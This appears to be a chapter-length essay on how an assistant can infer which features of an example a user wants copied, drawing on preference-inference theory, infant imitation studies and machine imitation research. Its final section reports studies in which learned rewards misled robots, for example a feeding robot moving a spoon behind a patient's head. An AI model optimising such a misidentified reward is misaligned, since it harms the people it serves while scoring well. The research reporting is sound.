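All of these figures assume that the user picks competently, so that somebody who wants teal picks a teal poster, apart from the occasional slip. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot infer this competence from the user's behaviour.

They model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π, meaning what the person does in each situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner *p* gives a compatible pair. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always produces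 π.

Suppose one clinic owner likes misspelled web pages because she finds them homely, while another dislikes misspellings but can't spot them. Both might send the assistant the same pages, with "recieve" in every one. More pages won't help the assistant tell the owners apart, because both would make the same choices each time. This differs from the poster example, where one more reference resolved the ambiguity.

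Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. Any compatible pair yields the behaviour once you apply the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum:

- The person wants nothing and simply has the habit of doing what she does.
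- She wants each of her actions for its own sake and chooses them perfectly.
- She wants to avoid each of her actions and always chooses the worst one available.

Each takes only a few more lines of code than a record of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of her would be longer, because it would need to specify her biases in detail, including how strong each one is and when it appears. They do prove that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the complexity nearly unchanged, provided the programming language is reasonable. So even if a sensible account were short, we could not use simplicity to distinguish "she wants teal and picks well" from "she hates teal and picks as badly as possible".

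In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want to win the money, having worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that he does hold them. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head might see whether she was estimating the odds or judging Bob's confidence, but would still have to assume that its parts mean what they appear to mean.

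People nevertheless make such judgments routinely and often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that these assumptions don't come from observation. With enough of them, inference becomes possible. The poster model makes two such assumptions, through a prior that covers only three ordinary wishes and a rule that users pick posters that fit. In the case of the two clinic owners, assuming that hardly anyone likes misspellings is enough.

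Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often and make mistakes at random. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this too strong, since human errors are often systematic. A person who always overlooks misspellings is not making random mistakes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a narrower assumption about attention, that optimising a feature during a demonstration detectably affects how much it varies. A robot can then compare patterns of variation to find features whose importance is unclear from the demonstrations, and ask about those. In a study with a physical robot, explanations focused on such features produced reward functions closer to what users wanted than other kinds of feedback did. The method treats attention as either on or off for a whole session, though the paper acknowledges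 that attention does not work this way in practice.

I don't think the theorem should discourage an assistant from interpreting ordinary requests. The clinic owner's assistant doesn't need to disprove the idea that the owner secretly hates every page she sends.

The theorem matters more for features that a user may not have noticed. Each extra page she sends shows again that she tolerates them, but not whether she likes them.

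### Noticing that an example fits several rules

If the assistant can't always infer *F*, it could at least recognise when the evidence leaves *F* open. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) call this *inductive ambiguity identification* and list it among eight research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They illustrate it with an old parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, and it had learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues want a system that would notice that it had seen no photographs of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about them.

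One method is "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and classifies a new case only if they all give the same answer. Otherwise it outputs the symbol ⊥, and a person supplies the answer. Given a bright picture of an American tank, the hypotheses "the user cares about tank type" and "the user cares about brightness" give different answers, so the learner asks. Under certain conditions, it makes no serious errors and asks only a limited number of times.

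Those conditions are hard to meet, because efficient versions existed in 2016 only for simple families of hypotheses, and the guarantee requires one of the hypotheses to be correct. In the gallery example, suppose the user chose the poster for its large lettering. An assistant that considers only layout and colour will still report a probability of 0.81 for colour, and its calculation will not reveal the mistake. If she then sends a red one-column poster with the same lettering, all three hypotheses fail, and the assistant at least learns that its list was incomplete.

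Language models can propose hypotheses far richer than those of 2016, but they also have to look for alternatives to their first idea. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models three numbers that fitted several rules and let them test further triples to find the hidden rule. The models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Prompts that encouraged them to consider counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the eleven, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already succeeded 73% of the time without the extra prompts. The prompts are easy to adapt to posters. Before starting work, the assistant can try to describe a poster that fits its preferred reading but that the user might reject.

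### Staying close to the example

Taylor and colleagues also propose a way for a system to decide what to make when its examples don't fully define the goal. Suppose somebody shows it 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and asks for more screwdrivers. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also admit a screwdriver that is cheap to produce but too tiny to use. The narrowest rule admits only the 10,000 example screwdrivers, so the system could never make a new one. A *conservative concept* lies between these rules and leads the system to make a fairly average screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues say it is unclear whether there is a single natural notion of a conservative concept.

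This suggests that an assistant asked to "make it like this" should, by default, stay close to the reference when in doubt. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Taylor and colleagues quote, warns that a system pursuing a goal that depends on only some variables will often push the others to extremes. A clinic page could have all five intended features but set its text in letters too small to read. Staying close to the bakery's page prevents that, and it also preserves qualities the owner values but neither she nor the assistant has thought to list.

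The clinic owner's single page is a problem because it shows no range of variation, so the closest match to it is a copy. Ten thousand screwdrivers differ in colour, length and handle, so a new one can stay close to them and still vary.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept might consist of the cases a system considers unambiguously positive. This works badly for the bakery's page, because an exact copy matches the reference on every feature, so every hypothesis about *F* accepts it. A KWIK learner checking whether its draft is "like this" would therefore find no ambiguity in a clinic page full of loaves, and would have no reason to ask. The hypotheses specify only what the page must share with the bakery's. The assistant has to add hypotheses about how the page must differ, such as "the photographs should show the clinic", before the copy becomes doubtful.

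The poster example's penalties, 1 for each unwanted feature copied and 2 for each intended feature missed, can also be applied to the clinic's page. An exact copy has three unwanted features, for a penalty of 3. A page that an assistant made without looking at the reference could miss all five intended features, for a penalty of 10. By that measure, copying closely is a much better default. In general, copying everything beats copying nothing unless there are at least twice as many unwanted features as intended ones. But these penalties treat all unwanted features as equally bad, and one of the three is the bakery's name at the top of a clinic's website. If that error alone has a penalty of 10, the copy's total is 12 and it becomes the worse choice.

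Staying close to the example is therefore safe only for features that the user probably wants or that would do little harm if copied by mistake. For other features, the best default is usually the ordinary form of whatever the assistant is making. Other clinics' pages use their own names, show consulting rooms instead of cakes, and often accept same-day bookings. Following those conventions would remove the worst mistakes in the copy without asking the owner anything, though the assistant still wouldn't know whether she wants the green.

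## Experiments on what people copy

Children face the clinic assistant's problem of working out which features of an example to copy before they can talk. An adult who shows a child how to do something also shows habits and accidents, and rarely says which steps matter. Psychologists have varied these demonstrations to find out what children and adults copy. Their results bear on the probability model's idea that a good guess about *F* depends on how the example came to have its features.

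### A lamp and a forehead

*Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001) describes the best-known experiment. Infants watched a woman pretend to be cold and ask for a blanket. For 13 infants she laid it over her shoulders and left her hands visibly free, while for 14 others she held it closed with both hands. She then switched on a lamp with her forehead three times. A week later each infant had 20 seconds with the lamp.

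In the three researchers' 2002 figures, 69% of the infants who had seen the woman with her hands free copied the head touch, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket. Of the 11 infants in the blanket group who didn't copy her, six pointed at her, often smiling or giggling, and then lit the lamp by hand, so forgetting doesn't explain the low figure.

Gergely and colleagues explain the gap by a principle of rational action, under which infants expect people to choose the most efficient means available. When a woman uses her head even though her hands are free, the infant infers that she has a reason and treats using the head as part of the method. When her hands are holding a blanket, she has no better option, so an infant with free hands can ignore her use of her head.

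Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose an infant starts with a 20% belief that using the head matters. If it does matter, the woman always uses her head. If it doesn't, she uses her head 5% of the time when her hands are free, perhaps for fun, and always when they are full. Seeing her use her head with free hands raises the infant's belief to 83%, while seeing her use it with full hands leaves the belief at 20%.

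The infants' behaviour fits this explanation less well than the percentages do. All of them also touched the lamp with their hands, and nine of the 12 who copied the head touch had already lit the lamp by hand, so they had good evidence that using the head was unnecessary. Two of the original researchers later criticised their own explanation. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely call it unfalsifiable as it stood, because it counted both copying and not copying as signs that infants were judging efficiency.

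### Was it the blanket?

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed that the strange sight of a woman tightly wrapped in a blanket distracted infants from what she did with her head. They repeated the two original conditions and added two more. In one, the experimenter wrapped herself up before a five-minute warm-up game, which gave infants time to get used to the blanket. In the other, she kept her hands free but put two boxes with red smiley faces on the table.

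| What the infants saw | Copied the head touch |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Hands holding the blanket | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Hands holding the blanket, now a familiar sight | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Hands free, smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The 73% rate is hard to reconcile with the rational account, because these infants had even longer to notice that the woman couldn't use her hands, yet they copied her as often as if her hands had been free. Beisert and colleagues conclude that infants copy a new method whenever nothing distracts them from taking it in.

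The smiley-face results are much weaker evidence, since the rate of 53% did not differ significantly from the rate in either original condition. Beisert and colleagues report a significant trend from free hands through smiley faces to the blanket, but the free-hands and blanket conditions already differed from each other. The warm-up also changed more than familiarity, because the wrapped-up experimenter played ball by kicking it, and the infants may have taken the head touch as more of the same game.

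Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues offered another explanation in 2011. Infants put their hands on the table for balance when they lean forward, so they may find it easier to copy an adult in the same position. In their experiment, infants often copied an adult whose hands were occupied but rested on two balls on the table. Beisert and colleagues answer that infants who were used to the blanket copied the head touch even though their posture didn't match the adult's. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, also argue that the 2011 results have other explanations.

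Király and colleagues tested the distraction account by changing whom the woman seemed to be addressing. In one version she called the infant's name and made eye contact, and in the other she ignored the infant, who watched from a play area. If the blanket distracts infants, it should do so in both versions.

| | Hands free | Hands holding the blanket |
|---|---|---|
| She addressed the infant | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
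| She ignored the infant | 5 of 17 (29%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |

The gap appeared only when she addressed the infant, and the time infants spent looking at her didn't differ significantly between conditions. The infants she ignored sat about two metres away instead of one, so distance may have contributed to the gap. Király and colleagues now think that eye contact and speech directed at a child signal that something worth learning is coming, so the infant accepts an odd method as the way to use the object unless an obvious constraint, such as the blanket, explains it. The action also needs a visible result. When the woman addressed infants but stopped two centimetres short of the lamp, so that it stayed dark, only one of 14 copied her.

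The infants copied loosely. Of the 28 who copied the head touch in the experiment with the ignored infants, only three ever used their foreheads. Others used a mouth, nose or cheek, or just leaned close. They may have understood the method as "with the head", much as the clinic owner may want "warm colours" and not one exact shade. They may also have aimed for the forehead and missed.

More recent studies cast doubt on whether this gap exists. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found almost no gap among 63 children, with 46.2% copying when they had seen the experimenter's hands and 45.9% when the blanket covered them. Their experimenter never shivered or said she was cold, so the children had less reason to think she needed the blanket. Age could also matter, since Gellén and Buttelmann (2019) report in *Rational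 imitation declines within the second year of life* that selective copying fades as infants get older. But the younger half of Heimann's sample, who averaged 13 months, also showed no gap.

Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues (2017), in *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction*, tracked the eyes of 34 infants and found that they watched the head touch equally in both conditions. This counts against the distraction explanation, but the infants also copied the head touch about equally in both conditions, so the study can't show what causes the difference in copying when it does appear.

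The evidence that infants reason this way is therefore shaky, but an assistant can use the inference whether or not they do.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children often copy steps that plainly don't help, which psychologists call *over-imitation*. In a 2005 experiment by Horner and Whiten, young chimpanzees and children aged three and four watched a person use a stick to get a reward out of a box. The person first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used it to get the reward through a lower opening. Both species tended to copy the whole routine when the box was opaque. When it was transparent and they could see the stick hitting a barrier, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless step, but the children kept doing it.

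According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, chimpanzees in a version of the lamp experiment copied the experimenter's strange way of switching on a light, but only if the experimenter's hands had been free.

Over-imitation doesn't disappear with age. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, cite earlier work in which adults copied useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers did. In their own first experiment, 84 adults watched two people get a reward from a puzzle box. One method included five useless actions, including removing bolts and striking an internal barrier with a tool. Participants who saw only this method performed an average of 3.7 of the five actions. Those who saw one person use it and another go straight to the reward averaged 1.0.

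A demonstrator may want a child to copy a step even if it has no practical use. Király and colleagues give the example of cutlery, which makes eating harder for a small child but which parents want the child to use. Over-imitation counts as over-copying, in the sense of the clinic example, only if the demonstrator didn't want the extra steps copied. Researchers who call over-imitation an error have usually judged the steps by whether they help to open the box.

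### Three explanations

| Explanation | Why people copy a useless step | What should reduce the copying |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken causal belief | They think it helps | Evidence that the task works without it |
| Social motive | They want to please or resemble the demonstrator | The demonstrator's absence |
| Convention | They think it is the proper way to do the task | A sign that the convention doesn't apply |

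Lyons, Young and Keil found in 2007 that four-year-olds did not copy useless actions if those actions broke the rule that objects affect each other by contact. According to Király and colleagues, Lyons's team took this as evidence that children automatically read a demonstrator's actions as causes, as long as the actions look physically possible. But Király and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Kenward in which preschoolers copied actions they had already discovered to be unnecessary. Those children can't simply have been mistaken about what opened the box. Kenward concluded that they saw the actions as a norm.

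Nielsen and Blank (2011) tested social motives with four- and five-year-olds who had seen one adult use an efficient method and another add useless steps. The children added more useless steps when the inefficient adult stayed in the room. McGuigan and colleagues repeated the test with adults and found no significant effect. After two inefficient demonstrations, participants performed 4.1 useless actions when one demonstrator stayed, 4.2 when both stayed and 2.8 when both left. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

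McGuigan and colleagues favour a bias towards conforming with the majority as the explanation. In a second experiment, participants saw three inefficient demonstrations and one efficient one, and performed 2.8 useless actions on average. The average was 3.2 when three different people gave the inefficient demonstrations and 2.4 when one person gave all three, but the difference was not significant. In the one-person version, the inefficient method was shown more often, but there was no majority of people to conform with. Participants may have taken the repetition as evidence about what the experimenters wanted.

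At the end of that experiment, someone pointed to another box and asked the participant to check whether it held a reward, supposedly for the next person. Useless actions fell from 3.2 to 0.5 among participants who had watched four people and from 2.4 to 0.1 among those who had watched two. Almost everyone evidently knew that the extra steps were unnecessary, which rules out mistaken beliefs as the main cause of copying here. McGuigan and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of pressure to conform, but it may also have occurred because the new request named an outcome or because participants had already opened one box.

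A study of 18-month-olds supports the idea that children learn conventions from their own group. Toddlers were more likely to copy the forehead touch from someone who spoke their language than from someone who spoke a foreign one, according to CEU, the researchers' university. After lighting the lamp by hand, more than half of those who had watched the speaker of their own language still used their foreheads at least once more, while none of those who had watched the foreign speaker did.

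No single explanation covers all of this. A child copying a parent at dinner and a student copying an experimenter with a puzzle box may have different reasons. The reason matters to an assistant because someone who copied a useless step by mistake will drop it when told it is useless, while someone who thinks it is the custom will keep it.

### The toy that played music

Most of these experiments don't control how plausible each step seemed to the child beforehand. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues dealt with this in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (2011) by giving children statistical evidence about which steps worked. Their introduction gives the example of watching someone make a peanut butter sandwich. If you see her wipe her hands before opening the jar, you might think wiping is part of the method. After a few more sandwiches, you notice that she always turns the lid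 but only sometimes wipes her hands.

The experimenter showed 81 preschoolers, four and a half years old on average, a new toy. She said she knew it played music but hadn't played with it and didn't know how to make it go. Then she tried five sequences of three actions, such as squishing, pulling and shaking, and did each sequence twice. Each child saw one of three patterns. In the table, each letter is an action.

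| Pattern | Followed by music | Followed by silence |
|---|---|---|
| One sequence works | ABC (three of the five) | DEC, EDC |
| Anything ending in BC works | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC |
| Everything works | All five sequences from the row above | None |

In the first pattern, B never appears without A, so a child can't tell whether A matters for the music. In the middle pattern, the music follows B and C whatever comes first, so the opening action looks incidental. In the last pattern, C alone may be enough to produce the music.

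Buchsbaum and colleagues built a model of what a child should conclude. The possible causes are the full sequences and their endings: ABC, BC and C, for example. A hypothesis is a set of causes, any one of which starts the music. Before seeing any evidence, the model gives a sequence *a* with |*a*| actions the following probability of being a cause:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) · e^(−β(|*a*| − 2))).

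A low *p* means the child expects few causes. A high β means the child expects longer sequences to work, perhaps because adults usually have a reason for what they do. The values *p* = 0.1 and β = 1.4 best fitted the children's choices, giving probabilities of 0.31 for a three-action sequence, 0.10 for two actions and 0.03 for one.

The evidence then rules out some hypotheses. In the middle pattern, ADC and AEC produced no music, so C alone can't be the cause. Either BC works by itself, or ABC, DBC and EBC all work separately. The second possibility is less probable because it needs three causes instead of one, but the prior gives more weight to long sequences, and these two effects nearly cancel out. If a child picks a hypothesis according to its probability and then picks one of its causes at random, the formula gives a 51% chance of a full sequence and a 49% chance of BC. For the first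 pattern, the chance of a full sequence is 78%.

A further 27 children saw the middle pattern from an experimenter who presented herself as a teacher. She said she would show them how the toy worked, including some things that made it play music and some that didn't. Children could then reason about the teacher's choice of examples, in the way Shafto and colleagues formalised. If BC were enough, a helpful teacher could have shown BC alone, so her use of three actions suggests that all three are needed.

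| Pattern and adult | Full sequence | BC only | C only | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence works, adult doesn't know the toy | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| BC works, adult doesn't know the toy | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Everything works, adult doesn't know the toy | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| BC works, adult is teaching | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Seven children left out the first action in the middle pattern, although nobody had shown them B and C alone. When a teacher gave the same demonstrations, no children left it out. This difference and the difference between the first and middle patterns were both statistically significant, and the model predicted the direction of each. It predicted the teaching result with no further adjustment to *p* and β.

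The evidence has some limits. Nearly half of the taught children did something else, and the children they were compared with came from the first experiment. Each child contributed only one attempt, because the toy played music as soon as the child performed C. An extra squeeze also takes almost no effort, so a child who wasn't sure about the first action could sensibly include it, like the assistant with the teal poster. Copying all three actions therefore doesn't prove that the child believed all three were necessary.

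Still, this is the clearest evidence here that people adjust how much they copy based on how the example came about. The same five sequences led to different copying when the adult said she had chosen them to teach.

### From demonstrations to requests

The lamp experiment suggests that the clinic owner's assistant should check whether the bakery had a feature for a reason that doesn't apply to the clinic. The bakery refuses same-day bookings because cakes take time to make. This constraint explains the rule just as the blanket explains the head touch, so the assistant should suspect that the rule is incidental.

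The features that the bakery chose freely are harder to interpret. The infant had to work out the intentions of the same woman who touched the lamp, whereas the assistant has to work out the intentions of a clinic owner who didn't design the page. The bakery's designer could have used any typeface, so the rounded serif is evidence of what the designer wanted. The clinic owner chose only which page to send and what to write about it. If she adds "look how the button stays in view", she is acting more like the teacher with the toy, and the assistant can give the button more weight.

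The experimenters' instructions also differed from a user's request. Beisert's experimenter told infants, "Now you can play with it!", and the experimenter with the musical toy invited children to make it play music. A child who leaves out a step and still gets the music has done what the adult asked. A user who says "Make mine like this" asks for a resemblance without naming an outcome, and the assistant has no equivalent of the music to confirm that it copied the right features.

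The adults with the extra puzzle box heard the instruction closest to an ordinary request, a single sentence naming an outcome, and they dropped nearly all the useless steps. A clinic owner who writes "I want patients to be able to book as easily as this" might also get fewer loaves than one who writes "like this". McGuigan's experiment can't show that the wording made the difference, because the setting and the participants' experience changed too.

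These studies also didn't measure how often people correctly guess which features someone wants copied. The demonstrators followed scripts, so they had no private intentions that could be compared with what participants copied. Measuring accuracy would require people to choose their own examples and record which features they wanted copied before anyone tried to do so.

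## Experiments on machines that imitate the wrong feature

In experiments with machines, researchers can compare what a learner copies with what its demonstrator was trying to do, because the demonstrator is often a program whose goal they know. They can also add a useless feature to what the learner sees and measure how much worse the learner performs.

### The brake light

The simplest way to train an imitator is *behavioural cloning*. A neural network receives what an expert saw at each moment and learns to predict what the expert did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a driving example of how this can go wrong.

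Two identical networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. The first sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both learn to predict the driver's braking accurately, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light doesn't come on until the network brakes.

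This is *causal confusion*, in which an imitator relies on something that accompanied the expert's action but did not cause it. Testing the network on more recordings of the same driver would not reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking occur together in those recordings too.

The example is hypothetical, but de Haan and colleagues cite real results with the same pattern. Dequan Wang and colleagues trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V, some with a record of the car's recent path and some without.

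| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions needed | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information predicted the expert better and drove worse.

De Haan and colleagues then deliberately produced the effect in five tasks: a car that has to rock its way out of a valley (MountainCar), a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They also gave the learner the expert's previous action, which appeared as a small digit on the screen in the Atari games. The learner's rewards approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew when it didn't have this information, but when it did, it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up.

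### Choosing among causal graphs

De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts from the possible causal graphs, each marking which features influenced the expert. An observation with *n* features has 2ⁿ such graphs, the same count as for the clinic's candidate sets *F*. For Pong, they used another network to compress each image into 30 features, which gives over a billion graphs.

A single imitator learned to follow any of the graphs, because training a separate one for each would have taken far too long. *X* is the list of features, and *G* is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features count. The imitator network receives *X* multiplied by *G*, item by item, so every feature marked zero is hidden. It also receives *G* itself, so it can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value happens to be zero. Each training step uses a random *G*, so after training, changing *G* changes which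 features the imitator uses.

The demonstrations could not show which *G* was right. In MountainCar, the useless feature carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's action, while the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707. A standard statistical test, which checks what each feature adds once the previous moment is known, would have ruled out all three as causes. The previous moment almost entirely determines the car's position and speed, so they add almost no information.

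De Haan and colleagues therefore collected new evidence in two ways:

- **Expert queries.** The imitator acts under many different graphs, and the program picks out the situations where the graphs disagree most about what to do. The expert says what they would do there.
- **Trial runs.** The imitator performs the whole task under one graph, receives a total reward, and tries again under another. The program gives each feature a weight, estimates the weights from the rewards, and favours graphs whose features have high weights. This requires estimating only *n* weights instead of testing 2ⁿ graphs.

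In MountainCar and Hopper, both trial runs and expert queries identified the correct graph. After tens of attempts, trial runs brought the rewards close to those of a learner without the extra feature. DAgger, an existing method that queries the expert about situations the learner gets into, needed hundreds of answers to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. In the Atari games, trial runs removed the damage in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but expert queries didn't help.

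The method also depends on a good list of features. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three features so that each number contained a bit of all three, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a robot policy that represents each camera image as 153,600 numbers. That is far too many to try every graph, but searching for a useful one still improved on the standard version of the policy.

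### Repeating the last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues noticed in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) that all of de Haan's experiments involved the same useless feature, the previous action. They called its effect the *copycat problem*.

Suppose a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A moment-by-moment record of the driver's actions would show a run of "brake" followed by a run of "accelerate". A policy that always repeats the previous action would predict every action correctly except the first "accelerate", but if it controlled the car, it would keep braking and never leave the junction.

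An imitator can learn this without a list of past actions, because two consecutive camera frames are enough to work out what the driver was just doing. Wen and colleagues tested imitators with two frames on six simulated robots, and measured how well a separate network could predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. The imitators were more predictable than the experts in all six tasks, with prediction errors 3 to nearly 40 times smaller. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

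Their solution adds an opponent to the training. Part of the imitator summarises its observations, and the opponent is trained to recover the previous action from that summary. Training rewards the imitator for choosing the right next action and penalises it when the opponent succeeds. The next action is often the same as the previous one, so the summary should not lose all information about the previous action. The opponent therefore also receives the correct next action, so that the imitator is not penalised for keeping information that the two actions share. A further penalty discourages unnecessary information in the summary.

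| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, with the new training | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The numbers are average total rewards. A second frame helped in five of the six tasks even without the new training, because one frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. More information can therefore help an imitator and mislead it at the same time.

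In the Hopper task, adding the opponent without the further penalty made the imitator about ten times worse at predicting the expert's next action but raised its reward from 293 to 683. Prediction accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to performance. Wen and colleagues did not find a significant improvement when the imitator worked from images.

### Whether causation is the right diagnosis

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that these failures come from *covariate shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets later, and that the causal explanation is mistaken. The learner causes this shift itself. Once it brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it was just braking, so it brakes again and ends up in situations the expert never demonstrated.

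Such mistakes can add up quickly. If a learner errs with probability ε at each of *T* steps, its worst-case extra loss grows with *T*²ε instead of *T*ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, *T*²ε is 10 and *T*ε is 0.1.

Spencer and colleagues object to the word "confounding" partly on formal grounds. In statistics, a confounder misleads when it influences two things and the analyst can't account for it. In de Haan's experiments, the learner could observe everything relevant, including the previous action. Ordinary cloning would learn the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent the expert's behaviour. Spencer and colleagues report that cloning did reasonably well when they repeated such experiments with better optimisation and different networks. They propose using a simulator to find out which situations the learner gets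 into, then giving more weight to demonstrations of those situations.

Even a million more recordings from the same driver won't meet the requirement to cover every situation if the brake light and the braking always coincide. Spencer and colleagues also concede that a cause the learner can't observe would do harm even with unlimited data. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example with a single decision, so mistakes can't accumulate. Under the original conditions, two imitators affected by a hidden cause score 0.721 and 0.688, against the expert's 0.750, a gap that could be mistaken for noise. If the hidden cause then changes, the rule they learned is wrong, and reweighting the demonstrations can't fix it.

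*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) describes a shortcut that doesn't come from a lack of data. The method starts with a large robot model that mostly works. A human operator takes over when the model is about to fail, and a small network learns to add a correction to the large model's action.

Let *b* be the large model's action, *h* the operator's action and Δ the correction. The target for Δ is *h* − *b*, so the small network's error is

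Δ − (*h* − *b*) = (*b* + Δ) − *h*.

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that outputs *b* + Δ to reproduce the operator's action from scratch. If the small network receives *b* as an input, it can subtract *b* and substitute any other action. Learning the correction is then the same problem as learning the whole action, whatever the training data, and the small network ends up replacing the large model's output with its own attempt at the action.

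Guo and colleagues solve this by hiding *b* from the small network and giving it only the size of the planned movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Adding the small network raised this to 95.0% when *b* was hidden, but lowered it to 40.0% when *b* was visible. With a real arm inserting plugs into sockets, two hours of human corrections raised success from 10.0% to 53.3%, while retraining the large model on the same corrections raised it only to 20.0%.

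Guo and colleagues conclude that no amount of data removes the shortcut. The theorem supports this, but it doesn't show that the shortcut always does harm. A large enough network with enough corrections could learn the whole action well. The harm comes from having a small network learn it from a few hours of examples, which is close to Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis. Guo and colleagues distinguish their case from the copycat problem, where the previous action merely happens to predict the next one.

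They also tried corrections on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that they could not retrain. They noted in its prompt where the operator had taken over and where they had handed back control. A failure largely stopped recurring after two or three notes about it. The success rate rose from 94.8% to 99.6% for putting a mug in a microwave, and from 0% to 50% for attaching a camera to a tripod.

### High marks for the wrong goal

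A machine can also learn from choices instead of demonstrations. Somebody sees two attempts at a task and says which is better, and a network learns a reward function that explains the choices. If *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) are the total rewards it gives to attempts *A* and *B*, the usual model is

P(*B* preferred to *A*) = e^*r*(*B*) / (e^*r*(*A*) + e^*r*(*B*)).

A second program then learns to behave in whatever way earns the most of this reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested the procedure on three simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using 52,326 comparisons for each robot. A program made the choices using a known true reward, so they could check what the network had missed. In each pair of figures below, the first is for a robot trained on the learned reward and the second is for one trained on the true reward.

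| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Learned reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned reward predicted choices well but rated the worse robot higher in every task. Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because fast movement was weakly correlated with success in the training examples. The feeding robot had learned to reduce the signed distance between spoon and mouth. In nearly every example, the spoon approached from the front, where a smaller signed distance meant a closer spoon. Past the mouth, the signed distance becomes negative and keeps falling, so the robot received more reward for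 moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

Several changes made the problem worse:

- **Distractors.** For the reaching robot, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features the network could see. Removing such features didn't help the feeding robot, whose misleading feature was the position of the spoon, which does matter.
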